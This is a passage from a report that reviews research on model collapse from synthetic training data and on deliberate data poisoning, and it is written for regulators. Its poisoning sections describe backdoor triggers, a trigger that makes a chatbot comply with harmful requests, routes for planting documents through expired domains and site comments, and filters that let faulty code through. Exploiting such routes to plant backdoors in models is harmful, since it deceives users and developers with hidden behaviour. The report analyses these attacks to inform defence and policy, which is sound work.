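The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times that of the first model if data are replaced, but only 1.63 times if they accumulate. For example, the tenth batch of synthetic data is a tenth of all the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted rule a tenth as far. Because the error is squared, the batch adds a hundredth as much to it.

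This guarantee depends on developers training on all the data, including the original data, and on each generation adding the same amount. The guarantee is also modest. In this example, a developer who ignored all the synthetic data would keep the first model's error instead of 1.63 times that error. One who found 99 more batches of human data would cut the error to about a hundredth of the first model's.

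Image models did less well. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a type of image model on photographs of faces and found that error rose even when they added generated images to the old data, though much more slowly than when they replaced the old data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include rarer details such as glasses.

### When more data stops helping

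Normally, a model's error falls as its training set grows. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked whether this continues if a fixed share of the data is synthetic. For a linear rule with d coefficients and a large number n of training examples, they found that

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here p is the synthetic share of the data, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the true one. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows but the second does not, so once the first is small, collecting more of the same mixture barely helps. The researchers call this "strong model collapse" and warn that a synthetic share of 1 percent can cause it.

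Later writers have repeated the warning with different numbers. *Context Collapse* (2026), for instance, gives the share as 0.1 percent. In the formula, any fixed share above zero leaves some permanent error, so neither figure is a threshold. The permanent error is one ten-thousandth of c² at a 1 percent share and one hundredth of c² at 10 percent. A tiny share can therefore stop a model from improving, but only after it has improved a great deal. If c² equals the noise variance, a developer with a 1 percent share would need about 10,000 examples per coefficient before the permanent error matched the ordinary error.

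The result depends on the synthetic data being wrong in a consistent way, because random mistakes average out in a large dataset. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the test data's, so human writing from a different population would cause the same problem.

The researchers tested the prediction by training a language model with 124 million parameters on children's stories mixed with imitations from another model of the same size. Moderate amounts of the imitations slowed the improvement from adding more data. The researchers expected improvement to level off eventually, but the experiment showed only a slowdown. In their theory, poor synthetic data generally harms bigger models more, although this can reverse for some combinations of model and dataset size.

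These findings are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stop falling without growing indefinitely. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared later models with the first one, while Dohmatob and colleagues compared a model trained on a mixture of real and model-generated data with one trained on the same amount of real data.

### Eight meanings of one term

Much of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, including:

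- any rise in error compared with training on real data alone
- error that grows without limit over the generations
- the loss of rare cases
- a change in how fast models improve with more data
- the appearance of output unlike anything in the real data.

The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not another. In one experiment with an image model, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence that collapse had been avoided, because error had stopped rising. Definitions can also shift within a paper. In the bell-curve theorem of Shumailov and colleagues, the distance between the fitted and original curves grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this happens because the centre of the fitted curve wanders, not because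 rare cases vanish. The field still had no general definition by the end of 2025, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that the most alarming forecasts rest on unrealistic conditions. Developers keep old data, their training sets have grown, and their filters have improved. In the simple loop that copies frequencies, the number of generations before only one item remains is proportional to the size of the dataset. Taken literally, people could train trillions of models on web-sized datasets before noticing the start of total collapse.

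Schaeffer and colleagues still expected models to lose some rare cases, but could not say how many or how fast. They noted that no theory yet covered a realistic case in which synthetic data accumulates and developers train on only a sample of it, although error appeared to stabilise in simulations. Schaeffer and one co-author had also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they were not independent judges of which assumptions are realistic. Even so, it is hard to dispute that companies keep old data, and this rules out the most severe version of the loop.

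### Synthetic text that developers choose

The largest experiment covered here found that some synthetic text helps. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text from Common Crawl with two kinds of synthetic text, both written by a 7-billion-parameter model:

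- **Rephrased text:** the model rewrote existing web pages, either in clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers.
- **Textbook-style text:** the model wrote new chapters and tutorials on topics taken from web pages.

At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Training on textbook-style text alone gave notably worse results, especially with small amounts of data, and the researchers compared this pattern with predictions of model collapse.

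Textbook-style text was more useful when mixed with some web text. Models trained on one-third textbook-style text overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, while models trained on two-thirds stayed behind. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 percent. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5 percent in small training runs and rose in larger ones. For both types, the best share stayed below 50 percent.

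The difference may be partly due to where the content comes from. A rephrased page keeps a human page's subject and most of its facts, so the rephrased set inherits much of the web's variety. A textbook chapter gets its topic from the web but almost everything else from the model. However, variety cannot be the whole explanation. Kang and colleagues found that web text had the widest range of words and was closest to the test material, yet mixtures that included rephrased text performed better.

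The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, so part of the gain from rephrasing may have come from cleaning up messy pages. A developer who starts from well-filtered pages might gain less. The study also covered only one round of training, so it does not show what happens if later models train on these models' output. It measured average error on fairly broad collections of text, and that average could improve even if knowledge of obscure subjects got worse.

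The results suggest that the effect of AI-written web text on later models depends on how people use chatbots. A draft that a model has polished is similar to rephrased text, while an article that a content farm generates from a keyword is closer to the textbooks. Several measurements in the previous section count both as AI text, so their totals combine potentially useful and potentially harmful material. The comparison is rough because Kang and colleagues chose their prompts with training in mind, and most publishers do not.

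### Learning when nobody can tell which data is real

Web developers often cannot tell which pages a model wrote. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) study this problem theoretically in *Learning from Synthetic Data*. In each round, a fixed share α of the new data comes from the previous model, and the rest is real. The learner keeps all the data but cannot tell which of it is real.

For the simple task of estimating an average, the synthetic share of the new data, α, matters most above one half. If α is at most one half, the squared error after t rounds falls roughly as 1/t, as it would with entirely real data. Above one half, it falls roughly as 1/t^(2(1 − α)). With 75 percent synthetic data, 100 rounds would cut the error by a factor of about 10 instead of 100, leaving aside constant factors. If all the data after the first round is synthetic, the error rises and levels off at π²/6 (about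 1.6) times its starting value, the same limit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found.

Models that sort examples into categories can make more permanent errors, again mostly on rare cases. Suppose the first training set contains no example of a rare case, and the first model guesses its label wrongly. Later training rounds add some examples with the right label and others with the model's wrong one. A standard learner follows the majority, so it repeats the mistake as long as the wrong labels outnumber the right ones. The wrong labels' lead behaves like a random walk that goes up by one with probability α, the synthetic share of the data, and down by one otherwise. When α is above one half, the wrong labels have a probability of 2α − 1 of taking the lead at the first step and keeping it forever, which is 20 percent when 60 percent of the data is synthetic.

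Amin and colleagues also proved that other learning methods can keep improving at any share of synthetic data below 100 percent. One method looks for examples whose label differs from the one the previous model would give, since those labels must be real. This works only because the learner has a copy of the model that produced the synthetic data. On the web, synthetic text comes from many models, including competitors' private ones, and a page has no single correct label. The methods are also designed without regard to how much computation they need. The proof shows that contamination need not stop learning, but developers cannot simply apply these methods to a web crawl.

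The effects may also differ between developers who train on each other's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) simulated networks of models that learn from one another. Error grew steadily for some models but not for others, depending on which sources they learned from.

### What one real data point can do

In May 2026, press reports said that a single real data point could prevent model collapse. According to Live Science, this worked even if all the other data was AI-generated. King's College London said in a press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), that one point could prevent collapse "in all cases".

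The findings behind these reports are more limited. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. They confirmed that maximum-likelihood training on only a model's own output ends in collapse. They also found that adding one real data point in each round could prevent collapse, however much synthetic data surrounded it. Whether it does depends on the model and on where the outside data comes from. Building a preference for certain parameter values into the training can sometimes prevent collapse too. ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where Marsili works, lists the version of the paper published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, with Di Sarra as a fourth author.

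In this work, preventing collapse means only that the model does not get stuck producing a few outputs. The model can still be inaccurate. One example is a model of counts, such as the number of emails a person receives per hour. If the true average is 10 and each round includes one real count, the model's estimate of the average keeps varying around 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2. That is about as accurate as an estimate from two real counts, no matter how many thousands of synthetic counts the training set contains.

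Even if these results applied to language models, they would therefore not imply that a model trained with a single human sentence per round learns much about the world. The researchers point out that large neural networks have far more parameters and work under very different conditions. Their result supports keeping some human data in every training run, but it gives no reason to think that a tiny amount is enough.

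### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic data can also affect a model without making it less capable. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues on "subliminal learning". The researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it produce data unrelated to owls. They filtered the data for proper formatting and used it to fine-tune a "student" model, which came to prefer owls too.

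The effect also appeared with images, computer code and written-out reasoning. A preference for owls is harmless, but a teacher model might pass on a malicious trait the same way. Removing examples whose meaning relates to the trait would not be enough to prevent this, because the examples that carry the trait seem to be about something else.

The researchers observed transmission when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from different ones. The effect is therefore most relevant to a company that trains a model on data from its own closely related models. Ordinary web text is much less favourable to transmission because it comes from many different models and is often edited by people and mixed with human writing. The experiment also covered only one round of training, and Xie and Hu list whether traits persist over several rounds as an open question.

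A regulator would have trouble finding this kind of harm by inspecting pages, because the same page could pass on a trait to one model but not to another.

### How damage grows with the dose

A regulator choosing between a cap and a charge on synthetic content would want to know how much harm each additional amount does. Nobody has measured this for the web, but the research narrows the possibilities.

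In most of these results, the harm depends on the synthetic share of the training data or on how much human data remains, not directly on the number of synthetic pages. Limiting that number would therefore control only part of the problem, because the synthetic share also rises when people write less.

A single synthetic page adds very little error. As an illustration, suppose the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues applied to a whole crawl of 2.1 billion pages, 23.6 percent of them synthetic. Replacing one human page with a synthetic one would then raise the permanent error by about two ten-billionths of c², which is too small for any test of a finished model to detect.

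The same formula implies that each additional page does more harm as the share rises. Raising the share from 40 to 41 percent adds almost four times as much error as raising it from 10 to 11 percent. Because the curve steepens gradually, it has no obvious point at which to set a cap. The theory of Amin and colleagues does have a turning point, at one half. But that result applies to particular ways of learning, and to the share in the data developers use after filtering, which can be very different from the share on the web.

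In experiments by Kang and colleagues, adding rephrased text reduced error until that text made up about a third of the mixture. At the shares now found on the web, synthetic text could therefore be making models better or worse, depending on its kind. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, halving c, the typical size of the synthetic data's mistakes, has the same effect as halving the data's share. A charge that treats all synthetic pages alike would not reflect these differences in kind and quality.

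The studies over several generations used very small models, and the large study by Kang and colleagues covered only one generation. A better estimate would need an experiment that follows large models over several generations, trains them on a realistic mixture of web pages from many sources, and tests rare cases separately. Live Science reports that model collapse has not happened in any AI system in active use. That is good evidence against a sudden, general failure so far, but much weaker evidence against the loss of obscure facts or minority languages, which would barely change an average score.

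Xie and Hu expect the early signs of collapse to include less varied wording and worse performance on rare names and subjects. Regulators could start by putting a fixed set of questions about obscure topics to each new generation of models, which could reveal a decline before overall scores fell. The test would not show the cause by itself, since a developer might also have changed its filters or trained a smaller model.

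## What deliberately false content does to trained models

A single article that a content farm generates for advertising money has almost no effect on a later model, but someone who plants false material on purpose may need very little of it. In the best-known experiment, 250 documents were enough to change how a model behaved. How far that result extends matters for regulation, because a limit on average pollution cannot stop damage that a few hundred pages can cause.

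### Learning from a false page and looking one up

A false page can affect a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights so that the words on the page become slightly more probable. If the owner later deletes the page, the model keeps whatever it learned until the developer trains it further or replaces it.

When a user asks a question, many chatbots search the web and add a few of the pages they find to the model's input. This retrieval does not change the model's weights. A false page retrieved this way can make that one answer wrong, and it stops affecting answers when it drops out of the search results.

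The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that planted five documents per question and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. A large collection offers little protection because the search program passes only a handful of documents to the model. However, the attack works on one question at a time, and the operator can undo it by removing the documents.

Planted training data is harder to undo and can damage a model in several ways. It can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. It can change what the model tells all users about a subject, such as a vaccine. It can also make the model worse overall. The amount of planted text affects each kind of damage differently.

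### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, often 0.1 percent. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 percent comes to about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of these saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on either half or double that amount per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned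 documents at random through the data. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one. The larger models' extra clean text made no noticeable difference. Each model also acquired the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after processing a similar number of poisoned documents.

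A likely reason is that the made-up trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so more clean text gives the model no evidence against what it learned from them. A false claim about London, by contrast, competes with millions of true sentences about the city. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any weakening from the extra data.

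The researchers found the same pattern with other behaviours. They further trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another test, they fine-tuned a chatbot to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples were needed for the trigger to work.

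### How far the result extends

Gibberish is a nuisance, but an attacker would usually want something more useful. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the several more stages of training that a commercial chatbot goes through before release. When they trained the language-switching model on more clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

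The largest models in the experiment were also small by current standards. JoyAI-LLM Flash, described earlier, trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, about 80 times as many as the largest of them. In a dataset of that size, the 250 documents would supply about one token in 49 million. The number of documents needed stayed constant while the data grew 20-fold, which is good evidence that it would not grow in proportion to the data, but weaker evidence that it would still be 250 for a dataset that large.

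Later work suggests that planted behaviour can last, but that the number of documents needed to plant it varies. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a harmful behaviour planted in pretraining could survive all the clean training that followed, and did so more often in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters, the largest size tested. With 2,500 poisoned documents, one version of the behaviour appeared on only 1.4 percent of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour and is not a universal threshold.

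### Damage that does depend on the share

Dilution works much better against a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training tokens was corrupted. They compared the perplexity, P, of the two models on clean text and found that

P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

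Here C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a developer dilutes the corrupted text tenfold, the damage falls by a factor of 10^a. Simple theories predict that a equals 2, a hundredfold fall. In the experiments a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Whatever the value of a, a small enough share of corrupted text does negligible damage of this kind.

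Dilution has also weakened some backdoors. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of preference data, the ratings of answers that developers use to refine a chatbot. In that study, poisoning less than about 5 percent of the ratings did not produce a backdoor that worked on every kind of request. The constant-number result is therefore well supported for some backdoors but wrong for others.

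In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short texts in training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model gave higher probability to statements favouring the planted choice. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained without these texts did so 52.5 percent of the time. This rose to 63.7 percent when the planted text made up 0.001 percent of the training tokens, and to 71.5 percent when it made up 0.1 percent. The increase over the clean model therefore less than doubled when the amount of planted text grew a hundredfold.

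Most of this effect disappeared after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions on clean data. The 1.3-billion-parameter models were then only 2 to 3 percentage points above a clean model. The smallest models kept more of the planted preference than the larger ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor. Ordinary instruction data may contain many questions that correct a general bias and few that include a backdoor's trigger, but neither study tested that explanation.

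In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a model's training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that when misinformation made up 0.001 percent of the data, the model gave 4.8 percent more harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them. Scores on standard language tests did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

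The medical result does not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. The share it tested, 0.001 percent, is about six times the poisoned share in the largest models of Souly and colleagues, and in a web-sized dataset it would amount to a great many documents. Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, and it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers. Such a check would be much harder to build for politics or product reviews, which lack an agreed body of facts.

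### How planted material reaches a dataset

All these experiments start with the poisoned content already in the training data. An outsider first has to get it there, and for a long time researchers paid little attention to how an outsider could do that.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that poisoning training data could be cheap. Several popular image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the images separately. Some of the addresses belonged to domains whose registrations had lapsed, so a new owner could have changed the images that later users received. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of either of two large datasets, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in the smaller one.

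The remedy was also fairly easy. A dataset's maintainers can publish a digital fingerprint of each image, and the download program can then reject any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted such checks. The checks also reject images that someone has harmlessly resized or cropped, and they do nothing about material that was false when the dataset was made. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

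Graf and colleagues studied a route that is harder to close, which is public comments on other people's websites. They did not post anything on live sites. Instead, they inserted test comments into stored copies of pages and ran the copies through the filters used for Olmo 3. Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl. The text-extraction program kept 71.9 percent of the test comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the remaining filters. The chance that a randomly chosen page could carry a planted comment into the dataset is therefore

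0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 percent. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo 3 data. To get 250 documents through at this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages.

This estimate is probably too high for many sites, because moderators and spam filters would remove some comments before a crawler arrived. It is also based on one developer's filters, and others may be stricter or looser. Still, filtering makes an attack harder even when it does not stop it. If a developer halved the share of comments that got through, the attacker would need to try twice as many pages.

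Planted comments also make the source of pollution harder to identify. The site's registered owner is usually a victim, so a regulator who traced poisoned documents to their domains would find thousands of innocent bloggers and newspapers.

### What protesters have put on the web

Some people now run tools that feed bad data to AI crawlers as a protest. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied three of these tools in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. The Poison Fountain service generates text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to crawlers in place of their real pages. Nepenthes and Iocaine trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time.

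Few opponents of AI seem to use such tools. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that described action against AI. Only 4.6 percent of those involved data poisoning. In communities devoted to arguing about AI, the most common action was altering images with defensive tools such as Glaze and Nightshade.

Even so, some of the output has reached public datasets. The researchers found eight public addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving this kind of material, and looked for them in the Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2026. The snapshots contained 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses, all run by the people who had built the tools. Nepenthes supplied 495 of the documents, a blogger's home-made trap 55, and Poison Fountain only 14.

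The total of 564 excludes another 4,353 documents that the researchers found on two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, because no Reddit post had mentioned those sites. Other protesters may run similar tools without announcing them, so 564 is a minimum.

One page from Nepenthes also turned up in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, when Zhang and colleagues searched two of its crawls, which together contributed more than 443 million documents. The page is nonsense that reads like English, with a passage about the Red Sox playing the Dutch. FineWeb's crawls end in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so searching them could not have shown whether that service's output ends up in pretraining data.

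Three researchers checked 322 samples from Poison Fountain by hand and found errors in 66.5 percent of the code samples and 69.6 percent of the text samples, including broken logic, misused software functions and invented facts. One news item described a baseball team that does not exist. A public filter for training code nevertheless accepted 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The filter tests the form of code and does not check whether it works. Three filters for web text kept between 0.1 and 50.8 percent of the service's prose.

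The 564 documents do not show that protesters have already planted enough to have the same effect as the 250 in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors are scattered over many subjects, and the pages from the traps are mostly rambling text, so they do not combine to teach a model any one thing. Their most likely effect is a general loss of quality, which depends on their share of the training data, and a few thousand documents among billions are far too few to cause it. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, so its actual effect is unknown.

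The code result matters more as a warning about filters. Someone with a specific aim could write code or text that is wrong in one consistent way, and a filter that doesn't check correctness would have no basis for rejecting it.

### The Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected poisoning for political ends is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers but publish millions of articles a year. Some researchers therefore suspect that the operators are targeting crawlers, hoping that chatbots will repeat the claims.

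In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit that seemed to confirm this. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Several cited the network's articles as sources.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed that explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. In their audit of four chatbots, 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the source was doubtful. They attributed this mainly to a shortage of reliable coverage. When someone asks about an obscure claim that no serious news outlet has examined, the Pravda sites may be almost the only pages a search can find.

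The two rates are not directly comparable. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to help spread it. That is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter the propaganda. NewsGuard's results also fit Alyukov and colleagues' explanation, since a claim invented by propagandists will often have little other coverage.

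Neither audit shows that the network has changed any model's weights. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article probably found it through a search. The network's articles may well be in training datasets too, but testing their effect would require comparing models trained with and without them.

If gaps in coverage are the main problem, blocking the Pravda sites would help only until someone else filled them. Paying journalists or fact-checkers to cover neglected subjects might do more, by giving chatbots better sources to find. Such coverage is probably needed most in languages other than English. Graf and colleagues warn that when a language has little text online, propagandists can more easily produce a large share of it.

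### Why no average concentration is safe

Regulators often protect a river by limiting the concentration of a pollutant. This works when the harm depends on the concentration, because more water then makes the same discharge less harmful. A similar limit on training data fails for a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents, however large the dataset is.

Suppose a rule allows a share k of a dataset's documents to be poisoned, and the dataset has N documents. It may then contain k × N poisoned ones. If a backdoor needs n documents, the rule is safe only when

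k < n / N

If n is 250 and N is 2.1 billion, the number of pages in the June 2026 crawl, the permitted share would have to be below one in 8.4 million. A limit of one in a million would allow 2,100 poisoned documents, more than eight times as many as the backdoor needs. The regulator would have to halve the limit each time the dataset doubled.

A large percentage cut in planted documents can also achieve nothing. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, cutting the number by 90 percent, from 5,000 to 500, would still have left enough to create the backdoor. Cutting it further to 100 would have prevented the backdoor. A charge on each page cannot reflect this pattern, because most of the harm depends on crossing a threshold between 100 and 250 documents, and the threshold differs from one behaviour to another.

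A regulator looking for backdoors would have to work out which documents belong together, because 250 documents that share a trigger may create one even if each looks harmless. Whoever planted them would have a strong incentive to make them look unrelated. Counting false pages would not be enough, since 250 different falsehoods published by 250 strangers do not create a backdoor.

Measuring ambient quality, as a town does when it tests the water at its intake, is also little help against backdoors, because a backdoor has no effect on a model's answers until someone supplies the trigger. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability. A regulator who tested every new model for general quality could detect the gradual decline that synthetic text might cause and still miss a backdoor.

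Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can even make a weak poison stronger. Like the researchers who studied owls, they used a "teacher" model to produce lists of numbers. They instructed the teacher to answer only in German, and its lists were for a user called Michael. A "student" model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers trained a student on the same lists plus 100,000 that an ordinary model had made for other users, the student responded in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

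Their explanation is that every planted list combines the name with the same task, so a student trained on those lists alone has no basis for linking the German-speaking teacher to the name rather than the task. The clean lists have the task without the name, which allows the student to learn the link to the name. Unrelated clean data had a much weaker effect or none. Nearly all the experiments involved fine-tuning small language models, so nobody knows whether this happens in pretraining on the web, where most of the clean text has nothing to do with the poison. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

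Developers therefore need protection against backdoors other than dilution. Filters would have to catch nearly every planted document, and legal responsibility can deter only people whom a court can identify. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what a finished model does, for example by having a person approve risky actions first. Such checks would limit the damage from an undiscovered backdoor, but they would not stop a model from giving a patient false medical advice.

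## How developers clean their own data, and who cannot

Developers already discard most of a crawl before training, mainly because poor data makes a model worse. If their filters also removed harmful synthetic and false pages at a reasonable cost, governments would have little need to regulate the people who publish those pages.

### What each stage removes

*Olmo 3* gives the number of web documents left after each stage of its pipeline:

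| Stage | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw snapshots | Nothing | 252.6 billion |
| Blocklist, quality rules and language filter | Spam and adult sites, garbled or repetitive text, text with no English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | Copies with small changes | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Standard text that recurs across pages | 9.7 billion |
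| Selection by topic and quality | Lower-scoring documents and surplus topics | 3.15 billion |

About one document in 80 reached the final training set.

**Text extraction** comes first. Common Crawl stores the code of each page, and a program picks out the main text and drops menus, advertising and footers. Some pages load their text only when a browser runs their code. Common Crawl doesn't use a browser, so it captures little of that text.

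**Language identification** relies on a small classifier, which can confuse closely related languages. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) point out that two large multilingual datasets contain no Montenegrin and more Bosnian than Serbian, although Serbian has more speakers. They suspect that the classifiers confused the languages.

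**Quality rules** count features of the text, such as the share of characters that are letters or the number of lines that start with a bullet point. They catch garbled pages, but a rule that requires mostly letters also removes pages full of formulas. *CuraWeb* found that the usual rules would have kept only 12.7 billion of its 39.1 billion documents. Its developers loosened some rules, dropped others and exempted mathematics, science and code, and so kept 34.2 billion.

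Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 pieces of genuine technical documentation through the FineWeb pipeline, which kept 0.3 percent of them. It kept 1.6 percent of the deliberately faulty documentation from Poison Fountain, the protest tool described earlier. The same rule removed most of both sets because of their format, regardless of whether the text was correct.

These rules may even favour machine-written text. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a European Portuguese dataset, found that two common sets of quality rules removed documents that were harder for language models to predict than those that remained. Machine-written text tends to be easy to predict. He and Govindan found that about a fifth of sites from 2026 were mostly machine-written, even after applying a standard set of quality rules to their pages.

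**Removing duplicates** works well against copied pages but less well against pages that say the same thing in different words. The CuraWeb developers found that ordinary duplicate removal had missed groups of up to hundreds of thousands of pages built on one template, such as salary calculators for each US state. They added a step that compares meaning, but even their improved method had a false-positive rate of 28 percent among the most similar pages. A content farm that uses a model to write the same article in a thousand ways would create a similar problem.

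**Learned quality scores** come from a classifier that compares each document with examples of good text. For Olmo 3, these examples included chatbot conversations, popular explanations from Reddit, and a collection of instructions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on English and French language models, describes the instructions as synthetic. A classifier trained on such examples could well give high scores to pages that read like a chatbot's answer. The CuraWeb developers scored documents on nine qualities, including coherence, knowledge and educational value, but not accuracy.

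Checking accuracy requires outside knowledge and is expensive to do for billions of documents. A well-written page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France would therefore pass most of these filters.

### Testing a whole dataset for synthetic text

A developer who can't tell which pages are synthetic might still estimate how contaminated a whole dataset is before paying to train on it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score based on three statistics:

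- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly phrases become scarce as one moves from common to rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is (they tend to agree more on machine-written text).

The developer first measures these statistics on text known to predate chatbots, then calculates

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of three statistics for the new dataset, μ is their average in the old text, and Σ describes how much they normally vary, both separately and together. With only one statistic, s would be the number of standard deviations between the new dataset's value and the old text's average. A high score means the combination of statistics would be unusual in human writing.

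The evidence for the score is thin so far. The researchers built 36 datasets of 20 documents each by mixing ordinary sentences with repetitive templates. The score rose with the share of templates, with a correlation of 0.93, but vocabulary alone had a slightly higher correlation, 0.97. Templates are easy to detect because they repeat the same words, which fluent chatbot text does not. Another test used text from four small language models. The score was higher for a machine-written document than for a human one 81 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the model, but each comparison used only 12 documents of each kind.

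The false alarm rate depended on how the researchers set the threshold. A simple method flagged 21 percent of clean encyclopedic, legal and medical documents, against a target of 5 percent. Setting the threshold on a separate collection of clean text lowered the rate to between 4 and 7 percent for every type of text they tried. Most of those documents were also made from templates, so real ones may be harder to judge.

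Computing time is another obstacle. On one processor core, the three language models took about 3,700 to 7,000 hours to score a billion tokens. At that rate, 10,000 cores would need 10 to 20 months to score the 20.7 trillion tokens used to pretrain JoyAI-LLM Flash. Graphics chips would be much faster, but the researchers had none to test. Running the models only on borderline parts of a dataset cut the computing time by about 62 percent.

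The researchers also did not show that removing the flagged text improves a model. They trained a small model on eight invented facts mixed with synthetic text, and it learned seven or eight of them without cleaning. After they removed the highest-scoring 75 percent of the data, it learned only five or six, because the cleaning had started to delete the facts.

The tests covered only English and did not include text from models trained on earlier models' output, the case most relevant to model collapse. Myakala and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to evade the score, and they warn that it could wrongly flag human writing with a limited vocabulary, such as text by non-native speakers.

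### The argument for leaving it to developers

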